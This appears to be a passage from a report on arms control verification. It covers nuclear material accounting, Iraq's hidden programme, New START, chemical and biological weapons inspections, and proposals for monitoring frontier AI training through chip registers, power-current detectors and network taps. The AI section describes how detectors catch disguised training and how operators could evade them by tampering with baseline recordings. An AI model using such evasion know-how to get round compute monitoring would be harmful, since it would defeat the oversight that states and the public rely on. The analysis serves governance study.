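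Even so, the first row of the table shows that a well-prepared state with highly enriched uranium metal could finish the weapon parts between two monthly inspections, before anyone had detected a loss or agreed on a response. Inspection alone cannot meet the breakout condition for such material, which is one reason the 2015 deal also limited what Iran could stockpile.

### Balancing the books

Inspectors check for missing material much as an auditor checks for missing money. The operator of a plant divides it into accounting areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and takes stock at regular intervals, usually once a year. The inspectors then verify a sample of the measurements and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

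MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

An ordinary power reactor's fuel comes in numbered assemblies that the operator can count, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. At plants that handle powders and liquids, some material sticks to pipes, some leaves in waste, and every scale and chemical analysis has an error, so the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF even if nobody has stolen anything.

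A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, adds 800 kg and ships 790 kg, its books show 110 kg. If the stocktaking finds 102 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg, exactly one significant quantity. The glossary puts the expected measurement error for a plutonium reprocessing plant at 1 percent, which for 800 kg is also 8 kg. The discrepancy may therefore be plutonium diverted to make a bomb, or it may be measurement error.

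Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 kg. To keep the chance of accusing an honest plant at or below 5 percent, inspectors can raise the alarm only when the MUF exceeds about 13 kg. A diversion of 8 kg would then trigger the alarm about one time in four. If inspectors lowered the threshold to 8 kg, they would catch half of such diversions, but they would also accuse an honest plant about one year in six. Lippitz and Strait described this choice between missed cheating and false accusations. Catching 95 percent of such diversions with a 5 percent false alarm rate would require the plant to cut its error to about 0.3 percent.

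Real plants can be larger. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1 percent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Officials reported in 2003 that operators at Tokai, an older Japanese plant, had recovered about 200 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. They attributed most of the difference to waste and to overestimates of the plutonium in the used fuel. The IAEA never alleged a diversion, but the accounts alone could not have ruled one out.

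Taking stock more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the plant in the example took stock every month, it would process about 67 kg between counts with an error of around 0.7 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would stand out at once. A patient thief could still take about 0.7 kg a month and reach a significant quantity in a year. Random errors partly cancel over twelve months, which gives inspectors some chance of seeing the trend, but the error from a scale that always reads slightly high keeps adding up.

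The IAEA therefore uses seals and cameras as well as accounts. After inspectors measure a container's contents, they close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, so they do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras record storage ponds and doorways between visits. Seals and cameras also help against tricks listed in the glossary, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for an inspection. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and made nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

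On-site monitoring depends on the host country letting inspectors back in. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it had no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power reactor since February. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*, Iran has since refused for now to discuss resuming other inspections, citing the security situation.

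### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Even perfect accounting of declared nuclear material would not have exposed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors. They found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium and designing a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites it had never declared.

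One of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium was to separate its isotopes with huge electromagnets called calutrons. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned them as inefficient. Western governments were watching Iraq's purchases for gas centrifuge parts, and few analysts expected anyone to revive a technique from the 1940s. The calutrons became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council imposed much more intrusive inspections. In June of that year, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

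Governments had asked the earlier inspectors to confirm that declared material stayed where it belonged, and the inspectors had done that. The IAEA had a formal right to demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that right to enter an undeclared site against a state's wishes, and it had little information on where to look.

Iraq had also planned to exploit the gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. It hoped to do most of the work before the inspectors returned, but the war interrupted the program.

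### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a review, Programme 93+2, to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The IAEA adopted some of the resulting measures under its existing authority. The rest required states' consent, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol. Each state decides whether to sign it.

Besides its nuclear material, a state with an Additional Protocol must report its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask for access to these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to a laboratory, where single particles may show whether someone has enriched uranium nearby. The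 IAEA can also name any other place in the country for environmental sampling, although a state that cannot provide access there may offer another way to settle the question.

The IAEA now compares this information with trade data, satellite images and scientific papers, and analyses each country as a whole. Its analysts map the plausible routes to a bomb. One such route is to take used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden one. Inspectors need to detect only one of the steps to catch a cheater.

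If the analysts find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the IAEA draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It drew this conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 with an Additional Protocol in force, according to an EU statement to the IAEA's board (EU, 2026). For 32 states without the protocol, it could draw this conclusion only about the material they had declared, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the IAEA's findings by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad. For 11 states it could draw no conclusion, because they still used an old exemption for countries with little nuclear material.

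The protocol closed much of the gap that Iraq had exposed, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can stay out. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in February 2021. The broader conclusion also rests on the absence of suspicious signs, and a very careful cheater would leave no such signs either. Work on detonators or computer models of an explosion may involve no nuclear material, and the IAEA's authority over such work is much weaker.

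### Counting warheads under New START

New START limited weapons that both sides openly possessed, so its inspectors checked declared numbers, which is easier than proving that a country has no secret plant. Twice a year, the United States and Russia exchanged databases of the strategic missiles, launchers and bombers at each base. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. Between these exchanges, each side notified the other when it moved, converted or destroyed a weapon, and by early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notifications.

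Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year to test these figures. Up to ten took place at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight were for sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots, and for confirming that the owner had destroyed or converted weapons as it claimed. Inspectors named the base only after landing in the country. At a missile base they chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose and showed them the warheads under covers, so that they could count them without seeing the design. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the procedure revealed enough for trust but little that would help an attacker.

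Random sampling works well against large-scale cheating, even when eighteen visits must cover hundreds of missiles. Suppose one side secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors open one missile at random on each of ten visits a year. Their chance of finding at least one overloaded missile that year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the cheater overloads one missile in five, the chance rises to 89 percent. Inspectors would almost certainly miss a single hidden warhead, but one extra warhead would hardly matter to a rival with 1,550 of its own.

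Negotiators accepted less accuracy to make counting possible. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. In peacetime the bombers normally carried no nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have found none to count.

New START also protected each party's national technical means, its own satellites and other sensors, as American and Soviet treaties had done since 1972. Neither party could interfere with the other's satellites or hide its forces from them in ways that impeded verification. Without such a rule, a country could lawfully roof over its missile fields to hide them. Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. This limit became important when the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020. Inspections never resumed, and after Russia also stopped sharing data in 2023, the United States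 had to estimate Russian warhead numbers from its own intelligence.

### A ban by purpose

Chemical weapons are harder to count because a peaceful country may own much the same substances as a violator. Chlorine purifies drinking water and was also the first lethal gas that armies used on a large scale in the First World War. A list of forbidden chemicals would either have severely damaged industry or allowed any poison that its drafters had not thought of.

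The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Filling a shell with chlorine is therefore a violation, even though chlorine is not on the treaty's lists. Making the Soviet-designed nerve agents known as Novichok was already a violation when one of them poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, although the parties did not add these agents to the lists until 2019.

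The lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A party may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical or protective purposes.
- Schedule 2 consists mostly of ingredients for weapons that industry uses in modest amounts. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice of an inspection at these plants and may stay for up to four days.
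- Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, have large commercial markets. A plant becomes subject to inspection if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, with five days' notice and a visit of a day at most.

Inspectors can also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because many of these plants could be switched to weapons production. The OPCW carries out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year, while several thousand plants are open to inspection. The teams check whether a plant's equipment, stocks and records match its declaration, and in particular whether it makes any Schedule 1 chemicals. These routine inspections cover only sites that the host country has declared, as in Iraq before 1991.

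### The challenge inspection

For undeclared places the negotiators created the challenge inspection. Any party can demand one at any location in another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. The procedure runs against the clock:

1. The accusing party sends a request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council, a body of 41 parties. It names the site, the rule that it suspects the other party of breaking and the grounds for its suspicion.
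2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.
3. The director-general tells the accused party which site the team will inspect at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country.
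4. The host has to bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival, and must already have begun recording the vehicles that leave. If the two sides disagree about the boundary they negotiate, but the host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours. Under a system called managed access, the host may cover equipment, lock away papers or limit the team to rooms that it picks at random. If the host withholds anything, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.
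6. The team reports what it found, and the Council considers whether anyone broke the treaty. It also considers whether the accuser abused its right, in which case the accuser may have to pay.

The three-quarters rule in step 2 is unusual because most treaty bodies can act only if a majority votes for action. Under the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, at least 30 of 51 council members would have to approve an inspection. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 council members vote to stop it, and no permanent member of the Security Council has a veto over the decision.

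No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years. A lack of violations to find could be only part of the reason, since the United States has publicly accused both Russia and Iran of violating the convention. Requesting an inspection carries several risks. The accuser may have to reveal how it knows about the site. The host has up to five days between the notice and the team's entry, long enough to remove a small stock, and if the team then finds nothing, the inspection appears to clear the suspect. The suspect can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. Governments have used quieter options, such as asking for explanations in private or inviting OPCW experts to examine a victim, as Britain did after the attack on Skripal.

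Countries subject to inspection have also prepared ways to resist it. A 1998 American law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such exception. Other governments have almost certainly noticed that the United States, the country most likely to demand inspections, has reserved the right to refuse them.

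It is hard to say whether the unused right to request a challenge inspection still deters anyone. The lack of requests could mean that the threat of inspection prevents violations, or that parties consider the procedure useless. The threat probably deters large violations more than small ones. A government could not dismantle and decontaminate a large production line in five days, and a defector or a satellite might reveal it. A laboratory that makes a few grams for an assassination runs hardly any such risk. Britain and its allies hold Russia responsible for the Skripal attack, and if they are right, the threat of an inspection did not stop a party from keeping such a capability. The OPCW trains regularly for challenge inspections, so it could still carry one out. But the first request now seems a much bigger political step than the designers of the procedure intended, and it gets bigger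 with every year that passes without one.

### Biological weapons and the missing inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention also bans items according to their purpose, but it has no schedules, routine inspections or challenge inspections. Its parties have agreed to send each other yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Many parties never send these reports, and nobody checks the ones that are sent.

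The Soviet Union showed how much a party to the convention could hide. Although it was one of the convention's three depositary states, it expanded its germ weapons programme after joining. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise at the time. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

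Negotiations on a protocol to add monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. Parties would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, a new organisation would have visited some of them at random, and any party could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. He argued that it would not make cheating easier to detect and that the visits could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed. The European Union and others had supported the draft because they thought declarations and visits would at least make cheating riskier.

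The American objection had a real technical basis. Biology has no equivalent of the nuclear "significant quantity", because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days. A violator can destroy that stock almost as fast, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine one month and anthrax the next. As a test, the Pentagon had recently built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment, which supports the view that declarations and visits would miss a small secret plant. They might still have detected something like the Soviet programme, which had dozens of sites, and visitors could have asked why its drug factories sold so few drugs.

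Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did not return to formal talks on verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus. Its ninth session, in Geneva in August 2026, ended with only a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily accounts by the British analyst Richard Guthrie. Delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft final report, but each agreed passage remains provisional until they accept the whole report. The unresolved parts include sanctions on trade and the role of consensus in any new bodies. On verification, the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding", and India wanted any arrangement to treat all parties alike. By the last day, a compromise had settled most of the list of topics for future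 talks on verification.

The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events also reports that some delegates are privately wondering about other routes. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as one option, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession. Even if the December session succeeds, the convention will still have no inspectors. The draft would hand verification to another working group, and the parties still disagree about whether that group's proposals could be binding.

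## Monitoring the development of advanced AI

A trained AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy within hours, so in that respect it is more like a germ than plutonium. But training one of the strongest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can find the buildings and count the chips, so most proposals for monitoring AI start with the hardware.

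### What inspectors could count

Ideally, a treaty would limit what models can do. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, and current techniques cannot reliably verify the inner workings of a finished model, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The board considers measuring computing power more promising. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

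Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Like the IAEA's significant quantity, a FLOP limit gives inspectors a number to check, because they cannot measure the danger itself.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty based on such limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Its leaders expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft is much stricter than anything governments have discussed, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist. *International Agreements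 on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty, under which developers above a computation threshold would face audits of their models, security and management.

The MIRI draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Before a monitored run, the developer must show its code and data to a new technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must agree in writing before it starts.

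Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would have banned it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and anyone can download many of them. The draft would allow these models to stay in use but limit further training on them to 10²³ FLOP.

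### Finding the chips

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. Any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident. At a realistic rate of use, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

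The table extends this calculation to larger clusters, assuming they run equally efficiently. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' rough estimates of how hard clusters of each size are to find.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Hard |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
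| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

The middle rows are the most troubling. At the same price, a cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford. It could exceed the limit in under two weeks, and intelligence agencies might never notice it.

Each party would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that an owner could not write off chips and keep them.

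Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes most of them, two or three firms dominate the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need Chinese cooperation to monitor the factories that matter most to the United States.

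Existing chips are harder to trace, and inspectors would have to check that a declaration is complete as well as correct, the problem exposed in Iraq. Investigators could compare sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and question the technicians who build data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which are difficult to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could sabotage the search on its own territory, so the register alone would not convince its rivals.

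A party that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, however, could pass the limit on the same day (bottom row of the table). That would not give it superintelligence, but the rest of the world would have little warning. A run a thousand times larger, of 10²⁷ FLOP, would take the same site about four months, which leaves little time for sanctions to work. Destroying all AI chips and closing the factories might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they propose an optional cap on yearly chip production instead.

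### Checking what the chips are doing

A registered chip can be used for permitted or forbidden work, so inspectors mainly need to tell training from inference (running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions). With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables at sites licensed for inference. The draft also provides for resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. If these methods cannot give enough assurance at a site, the owner must switch the chips off.

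*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, sorts the available methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. Governments could set up the human layers with fairly little preparation, but how well these layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Until there has been much more research, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers.

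*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if governments introduced them today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would need purpose-built monitoring devices in data centres and a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where they could run checks without revealing secrets. Some experts are less hopeful. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates of what it would take to build verification into chips ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

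Those reviews date from mid-2025, and researchers have since tested parts of the technology. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the pattern of permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

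The result is impressive for a method that needs no access to the operator's code or data. But the test used one chip and a very small model, and the simulated cheater did not adapt its methods to the detector. The monitor can also fail, sometimes without any sign, if the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or the operator has tampered with them. Kimpson also cites two tests from earlier in 2026 in which software that had learned from examples of training and inference told them apart with 97 or 98 percent accuracy, but some unfamiliar disguises reduced detection sharply.

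False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. One every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but 100,000 chips with separate alarms would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore an alarm unless many neighbouring chips raised it together, since large training runs use many chips at once. Nobody seems to have tested this approach in a real data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines the power draw of a whole site, but relies on simulated data for lack of real measurements.

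*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network tap that would capture all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The tap would not directly stop a secret training run, but it would make the results harder to get out of the building. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article from the second half of 2026, Amodo says it is combining such taps with reruns of recorded work in a pilot on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team that tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes what it finds, including failures. Amodo's article gives no results from either project.

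Governments could locate the largest data centres, station inspectors in them, question their staff and confirm that chips are switched off, but they could not yet rely on instruments to prove to a hostile state what a running chip is computing.

Military and intelligence agencies also use AI chips, and they have the strongest reasons to keep inspectors out. But a secret military data centre would also be a good place to hide a forbidden training run. This makes it unusually hard to reconcile the monitoring a rival needs with the monitoring a state can safely permit, a conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. The MIRI draft allows more limited access for inspectors and more automated checks at sensitive sites.

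### People and challenge inspections

The draft relies on people to report what instruments miss. It would protect employees, contractors and officials who report a violation in good faith, along with their families, from retaliation. Secrecy clauses in these informants' contracts would not bind them, and other parties would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues left out cash rewards, which governments might regard as paying citizens to betray their country. A large violation involves many potential informants, and a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme. However, an informant in a police state would have to reach another country to benefit much from the promise of asylum.

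Any party could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site on credible information. Once the draft's Executive Council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site before then. The host could not move a large computing cluster unnoticed in that time, but it could delete files. Each party would face at most 20 such inspections a year and would have a say in choosing the inspectors.

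The weakness of challenge inspections in the draft by Scher and colleagues is that the Executive Council must approve them. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses its voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead by default and the accused country has no vote. Challenge inspections would therefore constrain every country except the two with the most advanced AI industries, unless those two decided to allow them.

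The United States and China would still have the resident inspectors at declared sites, and the draft requires the technical body to pass both governments everything it learns. They would also have their own spies, and satellites and other remote sensors that the other side must not interfere with. Hidden sites would have no resident inspectors, so suspicion between the two powers would rest mainly on intelligence, which neither would want to disclose in full.

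### How the thresholds drift

Better algorithms and data let developers achieve the same results with less computation each year. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If it falls by a factor r each year, the time t until a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 10²² is

t = log(10²⁴ / 10²²) / log r = log 100 / log r

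This gives about 4.2 years for r = 3 and about 2.6 years for an illustrative r = 6. The table shows what this would mean for someone with 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold rate | Time on 16 H100s | FLOP needed, sixfold rate | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
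| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 2.8 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

At the threefold rate, matching DeepSeek-V3 would take about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026, two years after its release. The draft would have banned the training needed to reach that level of capability in 2024, but would only monitor it by then.

The technical body could lower the thresholds as methods improve. Its head could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States or China could veto an extension. But lowering the training limit would also require lowering the limit on unmonitored chips, so that a banned run would still take two years on the largest unmonitored cluster. At the threefold rate, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Inspectors would soon be looking for single chips,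 and eventually for ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate does not show. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. Another advance of that size could make the limits obsolete before the parties agree on new ones.

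### Restricting research

The draft restricts research as well as hardware. The research restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Parties could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or climate models would remain legal if it did not advance general-purpose AI.

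Even an imperfect ban would provide more time. If it slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about 11 years instead of four.

The ban would do science considerable harm. It would apply to ideas as well as to weapons or materials, in a field where researchers are used to publishing openly. Research that improves a medical model is often hard to tell apart from research that improves a general one, and the head of the technical body could change what is banned immediately, for 30 days. A lawful project could therefore become a crime within a week. Scher and colleagues point to American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has treated some information as classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. The US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing such information in 1979 but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court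 never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech.

To enforce the ban, each country would assign an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violators. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, auditors could work inside suspect organisations, and the authorities would keep track of where former AI researchers work. Another version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have the authorities monitor these researchers' whereabouts. A government could use these powers to harass its critics in universities.

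Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that unchecked AI development carries a greater risk of tyranny because a handful of people might end up in control of a superintelligence. Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends mostly on how likely one thinks superintelligence is in the near future. People who think it unlikely will see the restrictions as a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger.

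The ban would also be hard to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and perhaps a few hundred are critical to the strongest models. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But around 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A few people with ordinary computers might develop a new method without attracting attention, much as work on bomb design can escape the IAEA's notice when it involves no nuclear material.

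### Inference and small-scale training

The draft concentrates on training because checking inference is harder. A current sensor may show that a chip is running a finished model, but it cannot show whether the model is helping with homework or designing a better training method. To find out, inspectors would have to see the questions and answers, which may contain personal data or military secrets, or trust a program to examine them. AI companies already screen their own services for misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons. But they want to catch the misuse, whereas a state that used AI for forbidden research would try to hide it.

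Scher and colleagues thought the treaty did not need strict controls on inference because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption now looks doubtful. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo. If a model can do much of the research itself, interviews with human researchers will not reveal that work, and a ban on large training runs will not stop it.

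Monitoring inference may still be possible with confidential computing, which some recent chips offer. It lets two parties inspect a program together and then run it on data that each keeps secret, so that they learn only the result. In principle, such a program could report forbidden uses and nothing else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that current versions are probably not secure against every state, and the two sides would still have to agree on how a program should recognise forbidden research. The method would also work only on chips that inspectors know about, and many capable models can already be downloaded for free and run on other chips.

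Small-scale training would be harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues limit their six layers to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and do not claim that the methods would work on smaller ones. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that developers will learn to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would also have to cover small data centres. The register and the sensors would not help to monitor undiscovered clusters.

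Each of these problems gets worse with delay, as chips spread, training becomes cheaper and models become more capable. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, a limit on training comes too late, and inspectors would have to control every computer able to run the model.

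## Deciding that a state has broken the rules

Treaties usually describe inspections at length but contain only a few lines on how to decide that a state has broken the rules. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) suggests that governments prefer to leave this decision vague because any procedure they write for others may one day apply to them.

According to Findlay, the IAEA has more experience with non-compliance cases than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. From 1991 to 2011, its staff reported violations by eight states to its Board of Governors, which formally found six of those states in non-compliance.

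### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute covers the whole procedure in part of one paragraph:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general.
2. The director general passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance that it finds.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
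5. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. All the members, meeting in the General Conference, can also suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote.

The 35 governments on the Board make a finding by a simple majority of the votes cast. Abstentions do not count, and no member has a veto. An accused government that has a seat, as South Korea did in 2004, may vote on its own case.

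The IAEA Statute makes the inspectors the first judges of compliance, but since 2003 the agency's staff have not considered themselves bound to use the word "non-compliance". They describe what they found and let the Board decide whether the state has complied. Findlay approves, because this protects the staff's reputation for neutrality. Governments have pressed the staff both to withhold conclusions and to state them. In 1997 Hans Blix, then director general, was preparing a report on Iraq that the United States and Britain feared would sound too positive. They sent their ambassadors to tell him to stick to the facts and leave conclusions to the Security Council. A few years later, the United States pressed the staff to call Iran's conduct non-compliance.

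### How much proof is enough

The IAEA has no agreed definition of non-compliance, and inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore sets a lower test. The IAEA's Board of Governors may report a state if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to explain itself.

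Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that the Board can find diversion only if the evidence makes it more likely than not. The Board cannot infer a weapons programme merely because it does not know what some material was for. However, a state that refuses to cooperate commits a serious breach by that alone, even if nobody can show what it is hiding. Otherwise, a violator could avoid a finding by locking inspectors out.

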